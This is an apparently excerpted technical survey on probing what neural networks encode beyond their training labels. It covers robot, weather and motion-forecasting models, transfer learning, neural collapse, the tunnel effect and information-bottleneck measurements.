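Probes can sometimes predict a failure before it happens. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe on the part of each failed attempt before the mistake, and the probe could also predict the type of failure. But it was a recurrent network with 6.6 million parameters that read the whole sequence of activations, so it may have computed much of the prediction itself. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action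 Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear probes can recover how a physical quantity will change under a proposed series of movements, and describes a way to steer a policy towards a desired value.

Comparing a model at different points in training can help separate what it learned from what it started with. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) probed OpenVLA for the change in its visual representation from one step to the next. The probes did better on the model's intermediate activations than on its initial representation of the images, and there were hints from an earlier version of the model that this information had increased with training.

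### Mass and fragility

Mass is an especially useful test because it matters for handling an object but a camera can't measure it directly. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, probed seven robot models for 12 properties of everyday objects, using labels that the language model GPT-4.1 assigned from the objects' names. The probe for mass used the activations for the object's name and identified the heavier of two objects about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same test for price gave about 80%.

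Xu also ran the probes on each model's backbone. The table gives the change in accuracy from the backbone to the robot model, along with the changes that Bhardwaj and colleagues found for progress and failure.

| Variable | Read from | Measure | Change after robot training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task progress | Combined activations | R² | +0.14 |
| Failure | Combined activations | AUROC | +0.05 |
| Mass | Object's name | Accuracy | −0.08 |
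| Mass | Camera image | Accuracy | +0.08 |
| Fragility | Object's name | Accuracy | −0.10 |
| Fragility | Camera image | Accuracy | +0.03 |

Learning to move objects made their mass easier to read from the image but harder to read from the name. Probing only the robot model would not have revealed either change.

Xu then tested whether the models acted on mass. In a simulator, Xu made containers heavier without changing their shape, for example by raising the mass of a mug from 16.5 to 186.1 grams. The instruction or the image indicated that the container was full. Success rates fell, and most of the models lifted the heavier object much as they had lifted the lighter one. Three models moved differently, but in response to the new wording or the changed pixels, not the mass.

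This may be because the simulator gives all objects the same density, so a mug's mass in the training demonstrations depended only on its size. Imitating them did not require the models to lift a full mug differently from an empty one.

### Speed and direction in motion forecasts

Self-driving cars use motion-forecasting networks to predict where other road users will go. In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) fitted linear probes to three of these networks for speed, acceleration, direction and type of road user, and found high accuracy for all four. In one network, the probe for speed was 94.5% accurate on one dataset and 75.3% on another.

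These probe scores are unsurprising. The networks receive each road user's past speed, acceleration and orientation as input, so a layer only has to pass them on. The training target, a series of future positions, also depends heavily on speed. Changing the activations changes the forecast, which is a more interesting finding.

Taş and Wagner found the main direction in which a network's activations for fast and slow road users differed. Adding multiples of this direction to the activations changed the forecast speed almost in proportion, with a correlation of 0.99 between half and one and a half times the original speed. They also altered a test set so that everyone moved about half as fast as in the training data. Steering the network towards lower speeds then reduced the average error in its forecast positions by 64%. This is good evidence that the later layers use the speed direction.

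It is less clear that the other directions all represent separate variables. The direction for acceleration was only 11.5 degrees from the one for speed, and the direction from pedestrian to vehicle was only 10.9 degrees from the one for speed. Vehicles are usually faster than pedestrians, so steering a forecast from "pedestrian" to "vehicle" may do little more than speed it up. To isolate the type of road user, researchers would have to compare pedestrians and vehicles moving at the same speed. The direction from left turns to right turns was more than 120 degrees from the other three, so it clearly encodes something different.

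### Storms in a weather model

GraphCast, a weather model, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts its state six hours from now. It learned from past weather data that doesn't label tropical cyclones. But cyclones affect the winds and pressures it has to predict, so they resemble a shared variable in a classifier.

*Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) describes a search for cyclones in GraphCast using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. GraphCast has 512 activations at each of 40,962 points on the globe. The autoencoder represents the activations at each point with 32 of 4,096 possible features, and researchers compare those features with known attributes of cyclones. With so many features, a few may match an attribute by chance,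 so it helps to change one of them and observe the effect.

*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) changed a cyclone feature, which altered the forecast in a way consistent with the physics of cyclones. *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (2026) tried to correct forecasts of seven storms. Amplifying a feature related to convection, the rising of warm air, reduced the error in air pressure by 2% to 75%, with a median of 51%. Changing a feature related to the rotation of air near the ground reduced the error by 15% to 71%, with a median of 42%.

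The medians use the intervention strength that worked best for each storm. A forecaster wouldn't know that strength in advance, so the medians overstate how much the method would help in practice. Choosing the strength on some storms and testing it on others would give a fairer estimate. The results still show that the features affect the forecast.

*Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* also found features that were important for accurate forecasts but had no recognisable physical meaning. These features were related to the grid of points on which GraphCast does its calculations. A feature can therefore affect a forecast without representing anything in the atmosphere, so researchers need to establish what it corresponds to as well as how it affects the forecast. This is easier in models that predict orbits, where the underlying law is known.

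## Reusing a classifier's features for other tasks, and where they get lost

A transfer test shows whether the animal classifier would help someone train a dog locator with only fifty pictures where the dog's position is known. The researcher freezes the encoder, trains a new head on those pictures, and compares its errors on new pictures with those of a network trained from scratch.

Suppose the new head is typically wrong by 15 pixels and the network trained from scratch by 50. The encoder then provides something the network could not learn from fifty pictures alone. But if a head on an untrained encoder were typically wrong by 20 pixels, most of the improvement would come from the architecture.

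### Frozen and fine-tuned networks

In many transfer studies, researchers fine-tune the encoder instead of freezing it, continuing to train all its weights on the new task. This usually makes the final system more accurate, but a good result may then reflect what the encoder learned during fine-tuning.

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained networks on ImageNet with nine different losses and reused them on eight other photo datasets. One new task was to identify car models. Networks trained with a squared-error loss were right 15.3% of the time with their features frozen and 91.4% of the time after fine-tuning. Networks trained with cross-entropy scored 60.3% frozen and 91.3% fine-tuned. Fine-tuned accuracy therefore doesn't show how well the original features distinguished cars, since the two fine-tuned scores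 were nearly equal despite a 45-point difference between the frozen ones.

Comparison with a network trained from scratch helps here too. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) found in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* that pretraining on ImageNet gave minimal benefits on two small datasets that require fine distinctions. On datasets like these, a fine-tuned network's accuracy is almost no evidence of what the original classifier encoded. If fine-tuning beats training from scratch, the original weights must have helped, though perhaps only by making the new task easier to learn.

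### General and specialised layers

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, used transfer to measure how general each layer is. *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations* (2018) describes how they copied the first n layers of a network trained on one task into a new network, gave the remaining layers random weights and trained the new network on another task. They varied n to see how transfer changed with depth.

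Yosinski and colleagues found that the first layer learned to detect edges and patches of colour, which are useful for almost any visual task. Later layers were more specialised, which hurt transfer. Transfer also suffered because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during training, and separating them made the new network harder to train. A drop in transfer at some layer therefore doesn't prove that the layer has lost information. Even features from a very different task could work better than random ones.

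### Fine distinctions from coarse labels

*What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?* (Huh, Agrawal and Efros, 2016) tested whether a network trained on broad categories can distinguish narrower ones. ImageNet's 1,000 categories belong to a tree of concepts, so the researchers could merge related categories without changing the pictures. They trained AlexNet on 127 mostly broad labels, then tested it on the original categories that were not among them. A macaque, for example, might have been labeled only "monkey" during training.

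The test classified each picture using the original labels of the pictures with the most similar representations. This method has no weights to fit, so it can't construct the distinction itself, as a powerful probe could. Its accuracy was only about 15% lower than with a network trained on all 1,000 categories. There was no comparison with an untrained network, which would show how far similar colours and textures alone were enough to match one macaque with another.

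Huh and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on other tasks, including object detection, which requires a network to locate objects as well as name them.

| Labels used in the original training | Object detection (mean average precision) | Scene classification (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 categories | 58.3 | 52.2 |
| 127 categories | 55.5 | 48.7 |
| None (random weights) | 41.3 | 35.7 |

Training on the 127 labels gave 84% of the benefit of training on the full set for detection and 79% for scenes. Neither set of labels included object locations, yet networks pretrained on either set located objects much better than networks that started from random weights. The figures for random weights come from other papers, so differences in training may account for part of the gap. Because the researchers fine-tuned the networks, we can't tell how much information about position the encoders had beforehand.

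Very broad labels work less well. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020) reports that a network trained on only 11 ImageNet categories was worse at matching pictures from the same fine category than a network trained without labels. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) describes training on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection, with labels at several levels of detail. The most detailed labels gave the best results after fine-tuning on the standard 1,000 categories.

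However, more detailed labels don't help a network encode every unlabelled variable, and the best labels for encoding breed may not be the best for encoding position. *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) tested how well networks trained only on category labels could be used to locate objects. Coarser labels improved the localisation score by 4.3 points for aircraft and 4.4 points for birds, but made no difference on ImageNet. Coarser labels may help because a network can often tell similar birds apart by a beak or a wing, but uses more of the animal to recognise birds in general.

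### Learning objects from the names of datasets

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained networks to identify which dataset a picture came from. Unlike the object categories in Huh and colleagues' experiment, these labels did not directly describe what was in the picture. The three main datasets were YFCC, CC and DataComp, all large and varied collections from the internet. A network trained on a million pictures from each identified the source of new pictures with 84.7% accuracy. Twenty machine learning researchers averaged 45.4%, and guessing would score 33.3%.

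Liu and He then froze networks trained on this task and fitted a linear classifier to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

| What the frozen network had learned | Accuracy on ImageNet categories (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random weights) | 6.7 |
| To name the source among three datasets | 27.7 |
| To name the source among six datasets | 34.8 |
| To fill in missing parts of pictures (MAE) | 68.0 |
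| To match altered copies of a picture (MoCo v3) | 76.7 |

Unlike many of the others, this experiment includes an untrained baseline. Learning to tell three datasets apart added 21 points over that baseline, so training produced features that help to recognise objects. These features were still much weaker than those of networks trained without labels.

Object category was probably related to the dataset names. The volunteers noticed more people and scenery in YFCC, for example, and more products on white backgrounds in DataComp. A picture's contents are therefore a clue to its source, which makes object category a shared variable here. Liu and He also checked whether the networks relied on compression traces and other fine details. Accuracy was 68.4% even when they reduced the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels.

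As a control, pictures from YFCC were divided at random into three artificial datasets. When these sets were small, networks could memorise which one each training picture belonged to, but they did no better than chance on new pictures. The real datasets must therefore differ in consistent ways. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) investigates those differences, and *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) proposes studying them by grouping pictures by meaning.

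Liu and He chose the layer that gave the best transfer, so their results don't show how much information about objects reached the last layer. The last layer probably contains less of it than the layer they chose.

### Neural collapse

A classifier can keep lowering its loss after it classifies every training image correctly. For example, raising the probability of the right category from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the cross-entropy loss from 0.11 to 0.01. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied how the last layer changes during this phase. They trained 480 networks across three families of architecture and seven image datasets.

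The representations of pictures in the same class contracted towards their average, the class mean. The class means also moved into a regular arrangement. Measured from the average of all the pictures, they approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another. If there are C classes, the cosine of each angle approaches

−1 / (C − 1)

which is as far apart as C equally separated directions can be. For three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle, and for four, a regular tetrahedron. For the five animal categories, the cosine would be −0.25 and the angle about 104 degrees. Meanwhile, the head's weights for each class lined up with that class's mean, and the classifier increasingly chose whichever class had the nearest mean.

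If the animal classifier collapsed completely, every dog would have the same last-layer representation. No probe on that layer could then tell a terrier from a greyhound, or a dog on the left from one on the right. A probe could still predict each category's average size, since each category would have its own point, but it could not tell large dogs from small ones. Complete collapse would erase subclass and label-independent variables from the last layer, and keep only the information about shared variables that the label already provides.

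Researchers usually measure collapse with the ratio

(1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)

where Σ_W describes how representations vary around their class means and Σ_B how the class means vary around the overall average. The symbol ⁺ marks a kind of inverse that covers only the directions in which the class means differ, and Tr adds up the variation within classes, relative to the variation between them, along those directions. A value near zero indicates collapse.

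A low ratio doesn't show that the last layer has lost unlabelled variables such as breed or position. The five animal means differ along only four directions. If the layer has 512 activations, the ratio doesn't measure variation in the other 508 directions, and the dog's position could be readable from one of them. Complete collapse in Papyan and colleagues' sense, with Σ_W itself shrinking to zero, would remove both breed and position.

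Collapse is also often far from complete. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that in Papyan and colleagues' experiments, within-class variation was about a ten-thousandth of between-class variation for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but exceeded it for ImageNet. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse on two image and two text datasets within a standard number of training steps.

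*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) argues that networks that collapse on their training images may not collapse on new ones. In 2021, however, Galanti and colleagues found that collapse does extend to new images and even to new classes. Since researchers score probes on new images, they should measure collapse on new images too.

### Ten classes from five labels

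In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested whether the small variation left after collapse still contains useful information. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, into five pairs, such as "airplane or dog" and "cat or ship". They trained a network on the five merged labels until it made no mistakes on the training set and its representations had formed five tight clusters.

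Each cluster contained two smaller ones, which matched the original classes. The researchers applied t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in the plane, to the representations for each merged label, then used a clustering algorithm to split the points into two groups. This gave them ten reconstructed labels without using the original ones. They then trained a linear classifier on the last-layer representations with these labels. It recognised the ten original classes in new pictures with over 93% accuracy, about as well as the same architecture trained on all ten original labels. An untrained network would be very unlikely to score that high.

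A linear classifier can use variation that looks negligible because its weights can amplify it. If one activation is about 10.01 for airplanes and 9.99 for dogs, a weight of 100 turns the difference of 0.02 into 2. This works as long as the activation varies by less than 0.02 among airplanes and among dogs.

Separate clusters remained even after 1,000 passes through the training data. Yang and colleagues found these smaller clusters in the ResNet and DenseNet families of networks, but not in VGG. They also proved that a simple network with one hidden layer, trained on artificial data, keeps different groups apart when they share a label.

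The merged labels were also a favourable case, because airplanes and dogs look so different that a network can hardly recognise "airplane or dog" without learning to recognise each. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100, which groups its 100 classes into 20 natural categories. The network separated buses from bicycles, but mixed bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters. When they grouped the classes at random instead, the network separated them much better.

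Two dog breeds, like a crab and a lobster, are more similar than an airplane and a dog, so we should expect the animal classifier's last layer to separate similar breeds less clearly. Yang and colleagues didn't test position, and their experiment doesn't show that a label-independent variable would survive in the same way.

### Losses that improve accuracy but hurt transfer

Some losses pull the members of a class together more than others. Kornblith and colleagues measured this with

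class separation = 1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance overall)

where the distance between two representations is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. A separation of 0.35 means that two pictures of the same class are on average 65% as far apart as two pictures chosen from all classes. If every class collapsed to a point, the separation would be 1.

The table compares six of the nine losses. The last two columns show how well the networks identified bird species, first with the encoder frozen and then after fine-tuning.

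| Loss in ImageNet training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Class separation | Birds, frozen (%) | Birds, fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.35 | 55.4 | 76.2 |
| Cross-entropy with label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.42 | 53.6 | 76.3 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9 | 0.43 | 52.3 | 76.2 |
| Cross-entropy with a penalty on large scores | 77.7 | 0.60 | 48.1 | 76.4 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.64 | 45.4 | 75.6 |
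| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.85 | 21.8 | 75.7 |

Label smoothing trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct category, and cosine softmax scores each category by the angle between its weights and the representation. Like the other alternative losses, both gave the same or slightly better accuracy on ImageNet, but their frozen features worked less well on other tasks. Across the nine losses, those that separated the classes more tended to have lower average accuracy with frozen features (rank correlation −0.93).

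The losses also differ in other ways, so this correlation alone doesn't show that class separation makes features transfer worse. Cosine softmax allows a better test because changing its temperature setting changes the separation. When Kornblith and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08, accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 77.6%, but class separation rose from 0.56 to 0.77 and frozen accuracy on birds fell from 50.3% to 35.5%. Two classifiers can therefore be equally accurate on their original task but differ greatly in how much other information we can read from their last layer.

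Greater separation didn't harm transfer when the new task used the old labels. Features with slightly more separation did best on a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 of which were already ImageNet categories. The birds and cars tasks, by contrast, required distinctions that the training labels mostly didn't make.

When the researchers compared the networks layer by layer, the earlier representations were much the same whatever the loss, and only the later layers were affected. This helps explain why fine-tuning erased the differences, since fine-tuning changes the later layers most. It also means a variable missing from the last layer may still be available a few layers earlier.

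### The tunnel effect

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) looked for where networks start to lose information. They fitted linear probes to each layer, both for the original classes and for classes from another dataset. In a 19-layer VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, a probe on the seventh layer was already almost as accurate on the original classes as the full network. The remaining layers mostly compressed the representation. Masarczyk and colleagues call the early layers the extractor and the later ones the tunnel.

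Accuracy on the other dataset usually peaked just before the tunnel and fell inside it. The numerical rank of the representations followed the same pattern, falling to about ten, the number of classes. This rank counts the directions in which the representations vary, but only those with more than a thousandth of the largest direction's variance, so it could miss the small differences that Yang and colleagues found.

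Adding layers to a network without making the task harder mostly lengthened the tunnel. Training on more classes shortened it, but more images of the same classes did not. These results suggest that a network uses only as many layers as the task requires to separate the classes, and that the remaining layers compress the result.

All of these experiments used small pictures and at most 100 classes. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested whether the effect is general, using 64 networks and 8,604 linear probes. Their main measure was

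performance retained = 100 × (accuracy at the last hidden layer) / (accuracy at the best layer)

If a probe for new classes is 60% accurate at the best layer and 48% accurate at the last, the last layer retains 80% of the best layer's probe accuracy.

By this measure, 39 of the 64 networks had strong tunnels, retaining less than 80%, but four had almost no tunnel. Randomly cropping and flipping the training pictures raised average retention from 64% to 78%. Deepening one architecture from 11 to 17 layers lowered retention from 89% to 69%. Higher resolution helped, and so did more classes, even when the total number of pictures stayed the same.

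Harun and colleagues also examined eight widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet, some with labels and some without. Only the two ResNet-50 networks had tunnels, and the tunnels were weak. This fits Hong and colleagues' finding that position and size were most readable from the top hidden layer of a network trained on many categories. The animal classifier has only five labels, so its last layers are more likely to lose such variables.

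The probes in both tunnel studies predicted only the categories of new pictures. A late layer might lose the details that distinguish species of flower and still encode where the flower is. Researchers would have to repeat the tests with position to know whether it disappears too.

### Controlling the collapse

If collapse causes the loss, preventing it should improve transfer. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, tried to keep varied features in the encoder while encouraging collapse in two extra layers, called a projector, between the encoder and the head. To spread out the encoder's representations, they added a penalty to the loss:

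penalty = −(average of log dₙ)

where dₙ is the distance from picture n to its nearest neighbour in the batch. If two representations move together, dₙ approaches zero and the penalty grows without limit. In the projector, they fixed the weights in the same kind of regular arrangement that class means approach during collapse.

One study trained a VGG network on 100 ImageNet categories and used probes to measure how well its features transferred to eight other datasets. The average error was 41.9% with features from the encoder and 66.4% with features from the collapsed projector, compared with 49.5% for an ordinary network. Error on the original task hardly changed, at 12.6% compared with 12.2% for the ordinary network. Features from one layer can therefore transfer much better than features from the same network two layers later.

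It is less clear that the penalty itself produced the improvement. The new network also used group normalisation, which rescales activations separately for each picture, instead of the more common batch normalisation, which uses statistics from the whole batch. With batch normalisation instead, the encoder's transfer error was 52.0%, no better than the ordinary network's. The full method helped much less with other architectures, lowering the error by 1.7 points for a ResNet and by less than 0.1 points for a small vision transformer.

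*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) argues that when a network trained without labels is used to learn a new task from a few examples, the within-class variation that matters is along the directions separating the new classes. To learn "left" and "right" from fifty pictures, for instance, it helps if breed and background cause little variation along the direction that encodes position, though they can cause more in other directions. A classifier with a given overall degree of collapse could therefore transfer well to one new task and badly to another.

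### Choosing a layer, a loss and a stopping point

For a network trained on few labels, such as the animal classifier, it makes sense to look for unlabelled variables in the middle and later-middle layers before trying the last one. The layer where accuracy on the original labels levels off is only a rough guide. In one network that Harun and colleagues probed, transfer began to decline at layer 9, but label accuracy didn't reach 95% of its final value until layer 14. It is safer to fit a probe for the variable at every layer and choose the best layer using pictures set aside for that purpose. With a large network trained on many categories and varied, high-resolution pictures, the last hidden layer may do just as well.

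The choice of training loss matters most if only the last layer is available. Plain cross-entropy usually preserves more information for other tasks there than label smoothing does, and much more than squared error.

It is harder to give a rule for how long to train. Training long after the network stops making mistakes on its training data encourages collapse, and Yang and colleagues found that the ten original classes shaped the representations before the five merged labels did. Both findings favour using an earlier version of the network. However, Masarczyk and colleagues saw the rank of the deeper layers fall within the first 75 training steps, and in Kornblith and colleagues' cross-entropy networks, class separation peaked early and then declined.

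Researchers who control the training should therefore save several versions of the model and test them all. If they have no labels for the variable they care about, they can use the ratio of within-class to between-class variation as a guide. *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) describes a stopping rule based on such a ratio. In eight training runs, the rule stopped at most 50 passes through the data away from the best point for the new task, but it improved on training to the end by an average of only about 0.4 percentage points. Changing the layer or the loss made a far larger difference in the experiments above.

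## First explanation: nothing in the training loss removes the variable

A picture of a terrier contains the terrier's position. The simplest explanation for finding position in a network's representation is therefore that the layers passed it on from the input and nothing in the training loss removed it. If this is the whole explanation, a probe should predict position no more accurately from a trained network than from an untrained one.

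Cross-entropy loss depends on the representation only through the probabilities that the head computes from it. Suppose that one activation in the last layer, a, tracks the animal's horizontal position. The effect on the loss of a small change in a is

∂loss/∂a = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) vₖ

where pₖ is the probability given to category k, yₖ is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others, and vₖ is the head's weight on a for category k. If the head gives a the same weight for every category, the sum is zero, because the pₖ and the yₖ both add up to one. The loss then gives gradient descent no reason to strengthen the activation or to remove it.

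At the start of training the head's weights are random, so position disturbs the scores. Training can reduce the disturbance by removing position from the encoder or by evening out the head's weights. Many researchers also add weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. This slightly penalizes keeping position if the weights that carry it serve no other purpose.

### What random layers pass on

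*Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that the input of a wide network can be reconstructed almost perfectly at the start of training. The paper relates this to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about random projections. By the lemma, n points can be mapped into a space with on the order of log n / ε² dimensions while every distance between them stays within a factor of 1 ± ε. Because of the logarithm, going from a thousand points to a million only doubles the number of dimensions needed.

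A ReLU, the most common non-linear function in image networks, replaces negative sums with zero, but a wide layer can still preserve the information in them. If one unit computes max(0, s) and another computes max(0, −s), subtracting the second from the first gives back s. With many random units, some respond on each side of zero, and later layers or a probe can combine their outputs.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, with probability one, a transformer with random weights gives different inputs different representations at every layer. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves the same for a language model's final representation of a text, and shows that it remains true after any finite number of gradient descent steps. These proofs guarantee that the information is present, but two representations can still differ by so little that no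 practical probe could tell them apart.

If an untrained network already gives every picture its own representation, training can only make position easier or harder to read from that representation. A comparison of the trained and untrained networks therefore has to use the same kind of probe on both.

Earlier experiments partly support this explanation. Untrained networks contain number detectors too, and random weights accounted for well over half of the above-chance performance in reading race from chest X-rays. But passing on information from the input can't explain why training raised the scores for race, or why learning to name the source of a picture raised accuracy on ImageNet categories from 6.7% to 27.7%.

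### Adding a variable without changing the predictions

Sevetlidis makes the argument about the loss exact. Take any encoder h and head c, and choose any quantity q(x) that we can compute from the picture, such as the animal's horizontal position. Build a new encoder that outputs the old representation with q(x) attached:

h′(x) = (h(x), q(x))

Then build a new head that ignores the addition:

c′(u, v) = c(u)

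For every picture, c′(h′(x)) = c(h(x)). The two classifiers make identical predictions, so they have the same accuracy and the same loss under any loss function. But a probe can read position perfectly from the new representation, even if the old one contained no information about it.

The construction also works in reverse, by deleting a quantity that the head ignores. Good predictions therefore can't show whether an encoder contains position. Sevetlidis proves that, in general, predictions reveal a property of the representation only if every permitted pair of encoder and head that makes those predictions has that property.

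To illustrate the rule, Sevetlidis attached extra information to the representations of several image classifiers. One classifier named objects in pictures of different styles, such as photographs and clip art. Attaching the style raised a probe's accuracy at identifying it from 66.7% to 100% and left the classifier's predictions unchanged. The result follows from the construction, so it is not evidence about what training does.

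Some restrictions on the network let us infer more about the representation from the predictions. If the head gives a different output for every representation that the encoder can produce, and moving the dog never changes the output, then moving the dog can't change the representation either. We can't infer this with an ordinary head. The output of a head for five categories doesn't depend on most of the directions in a large representation, so the representation could vary with the dog's position along any of them.

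Sevetlidis also compared networks that were free to learn different representations. The networks classified birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and the unlabelled variable was whether the background was water or land. All the networks started from ImageNet weights, and Sevetlidis chose versions with similar accuracy and loss.

| Training method | Bird accuracy (%) | Background probe (%) | Effective rank |
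|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7 | 88.7 | 35.7 |
| Bottleneck | 88.3 | 82.1 | 1.9 |
| Information penalty | 88.8 | 85.5 | 1.8 |
| Penalty for changing when the picture is altered | 89.0 | 89.3 | 20.8 |

Effective rank estimates how many directions the representations vary along. Two of the methods reduced it from about 36 to about 2 without hurting accuracy, so ordinary training had kept a lot of variation that the task didn't need. The background remained fairly readable even then. Most of the waterbirds in the training pictures appear over water, so the background helps predict the label, and keeping it helps lower the loss.

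### Trained layers compared with random ones

The first explanation predicts that training adds nothing. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) came close to testing this in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*. They studied nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and four trained on smaller images. For each layer, they took small patches of the layer's input, passed them through either the trained weights or random ones, and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the patches from the output. They scored the reconstructions by R² on new patches.

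Averaged over layers, R² was lower with trained weights than with random weights in 10 of the 13 networks, so trained layers usually passed on slightly less of their input. The difference, trained minus random, ranged from −0.103 for AlexNet to +0.039 for a ResNet18 trained on small pictures. In four networks the two values differed by less than 0.01, which Spiridonov and colleagues consider too small to interpret.

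These small averages combine larger changes that partly cancel out. Spiridonov and colleagues copied single properties of the trained weights into random layers. Copying the directions to which the trained filters respond raised R² in 11 of the 13 networks. Copying the relative strengths of those responses lowered R² in all 13, as did making each unit active as often as in the trained network. In ResNet50, these three properties changed R² by +0.035, −0.021 and −0.022, while training as a whole changed it by only −0.003.

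The architecture mattered more. In seven of the ImageNet networks, R² for trained layers with filters larger than one pixel fell from near 1.0 at the start to 0.4 or less by the final layer. The best predictor of R² was the number of directions a layer's input varied along, relative to the number of channels in its output. A layer with too few channels for its input has to lose some information, whatever the loss function rewards. Four layers of ResNet50 had the same shape, but one had an R² of 0.85 and the others had 0.38 to 0.52. The input to the layer with the R² of 0.85 varied along about half as many directions as the inputs to the others.

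The test doesn't directly measure a variable such as position. R² gives most weight to whatever varies most in a patch, so a layer could score worse because it lost background texture, even if it made the animal easier to locate. An animal's position in the frame also depends on which patches it occupies, and the decoder receives only one patch at a time. In both conditions, the inputs to each layer came from a trained network, so the experiment shows what one layer's weights do, not what training does to the whole network.

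### The claim that training compresses

Some researchers have argued that training does remove irrelevant information, even though the loss doesn't ask for it. Information bottleneck theory describes the ideal representation Z of an input X with label Y as the one that minimises

I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y)

where I is mutual information and β sets how much information about the label is worth. The first term penalises everything that the representation retains about the input. Cross-entropy has no such term, but Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed in 2015 that training a deep network approximates this objective anyway. As *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) recounts, they expected a fitting phase, in which the layers gain information about the label, followed by a compression phase, in which they lose irrelevant information about the input.

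Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in 2017 in small networks that sorted strings of 12 binary digits into two classes. To estimate mutual information, they divided the range of each activation into bins and treated values in the same bin as equal.

Saxe and colleagues challenged the result in 2018. According to *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), they trained the same network once with tanh activations and once with ReLUs. The tanh version compressed, but the ReLU version compressed only in its last layer, which used a function that, like tanh, flattens out at both ends.

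The estimate depends on the activation function. Suppose two inputs give a unit the sums 0.5 and 1. Tanh turns these into 0.46 and 0.76, which fall into different bins if we divide the range from −1 to 1 into 30. If training makes the weights five times larger, the sums become 2.5 and 5, and tanh turns them into 0.987 and 0.9999. Both are now in the top bin, so the estimate counts the difference between the inputs as lost, even though the exact activations still differ. A ReLU would output 2.5 and 5, which are further apart than before.

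Later studies did not settle the matter. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adjusted the bins to the range of the activations and found that some ReLU networks compressed and others didn't. The results showed no distinct phases when averaged over 50 random starts. Gabrié and colleagues found in 2019 that ReLU networks can compress when the input contains information irrelevant to the task, the case that matters for unlabelled variables. The 2023 review *To Compress or Not to Compress* calls the results for supervised networks inconsistent. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reports clear compression phases where the standard theory does not, but it changes the quantity being measured.

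### Measurements in binary networks

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, explain why many of these measurements conflict. In an ordinary network with continuous inputs and no randomness, the true mutual information between input and representation is infinite, so the finite estimates mostly reflect how tightly the activations cluster.

They avoided this problem by training networks whose hidden units output only 0 or 1. The information such a layer has about its input is the entropy of its patterns of zeros and ones, which is finite, but a good estimate still requires enough data. With 10,000 test pictures, the estimates are reliable for layers of up to about ten units, which have 1,024 possible patterns. A layer of 20 units has over a million. Nearly every picture might then have its own pattern, and the estimate would be close to log₂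 10,000, or 13.3 bits, however much information the layer really had. Several earlier studies had used layers too wide for their data.

Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks on four datasets and measured only the narrow layers. Most of these layers ended training with at least 25% less information about the input than at their peak. In one network that recognised handwritten digits with 96.8% accuracy, the last hidden layer ended with slightly more than 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) of information about the input. Its activation patterns had mostly collapsed to ten, apparently one for each digit. Such a layer would have almost no capacity left to encode the slant or thickness of the writing.

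So training can remove unlabelled information, even without an explicit penalty for keeping it. This agrees with the evidence from neural collapse, but the measured layers had at most ten binary units, while the last layers of most image classifiers have hundreds of continuous ones. Compression also wasn't a reliable sign of a better classifier. Across datasets and architectures, the rank correlation between accuracy and the information that remained ranged from −0.76 to +0.86.

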